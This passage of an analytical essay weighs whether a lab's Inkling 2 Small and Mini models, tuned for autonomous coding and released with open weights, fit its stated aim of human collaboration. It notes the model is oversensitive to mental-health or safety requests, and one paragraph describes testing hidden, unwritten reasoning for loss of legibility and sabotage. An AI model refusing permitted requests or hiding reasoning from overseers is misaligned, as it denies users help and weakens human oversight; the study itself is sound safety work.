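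Unlike the first generation, Inkling 2 Small can't process audio. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports the weaknesses the lab listed. The model isn't fully optimised for conversation: it formats text poorly, uses too many forward slashes, and is oversensitive to requests that touch on mental health or users' safety. It is also wordy, and sometimes calls the wrong tool when it has many to choose from. A person talking to the model all afternoon would notice these limitations, though they wouldn't matter much in an agent that codes overnight.

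At launch the lab kept the weights closed and said it meant to release them a week later, after outside safety testing.

Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) again describes long agentic work as the model's greatest strength. The model scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, more than any other open model with under 100 billion parameters. Its weights are open, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. Thinking Machines ran it offline on a flight, where it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

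Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. This bears on the lab's complaint in May that people can understand too little of a model's work, because reading a model's written reasoning is one way to oversee it. The lab tested a research version that can vary the number of passes, and used a time horizon to measure how much it could do without written reasoning. The time horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. As the passes increased, the model's written reasoning got shorter but stayed legible, and the model showed no growing tendency towards sabotage.

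### Has the lab joined the race it criticised?

A critic could argue from the November announcements alone that the lab's models haven't followed its case for collaboration. Six months after complaining about the industry's emphasis on autonomy, the lab was training on enormous numbers of long coding tasks, advertising gains in autonomous work and selling a model that couldn't process audio. Meanwhile, the interaction model remained unavailable.

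But the May plan paired the interaction model with a background model, and the system would not be very useful if the background model couldn't reason for long or use tools. The background model also doesn't need to process audio, as long as it gets a written record of what the user said. On this view, Inkling 2 Small is the background model that was missing. It might also become an interaction model itself. The lab said in May that its larger models were too slow for live use, but Inkling 2 Small uses only 17 billion parameters at a time, about 40% more than TML-Interaction-Small.

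The open weights fit the July essay regardless of what happens with live interaction. If a model runs on a laptop, a person can own it in the ordinary sense, without renting a data centre. The lab has released several general models with open weights in under five months, so its record on ownership is much better than its record on collaboration.

The lab may also emphasize coding because it is easier to train than collaboration. A computer can check a program thousands of times an hour, but a person who clarifies and corrects is slow and expensive, and simulated users are a poor substitute. Murati had conceded something similar in June. A small company that needs a competitive model would be drawn to coding whatever it believed. This probably explains much of the emphasis, but it also weakens the lab's criticism of its rivals, who may put autonomy first for the same practical reason and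 not because they think little of collaboration.

Better coding scores can't show whether the lab has changed its mind, because it would also want them if it were building a background model. Releasing an interaction model that uses Inkling 2 in the background would be strong evidence that the lab is keeping to its plan. Figures for how it divides staff and computing power between live interaction and autonomous work would also be strong evidence, since its May complaint was about priorities. If another generation arrives without audio and the lab still hasn't released the interaction models, the critic's reading will be hard to dispute.

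The best evidence would be how the new agents respond when a user corrects them mid-task. The agent that graded Inkling 2 Small's approach could in principle also reward responding well to correction, if the training tasks included a user who interrupts.

Outsiders can check this themselves, because Tinker offers both Inkling and Inkling 2 Small. They could ask each model for the same sales report, mention halfway through that the regional boundaries have changed, and count the charts that are wrong. In other runs, they could give the correction only after the report was finished. If Inkling 2 Small writes a much better report when left alone but handles the interruption no better than Inkling, its training has improved its autonomous work but not its collaboration.
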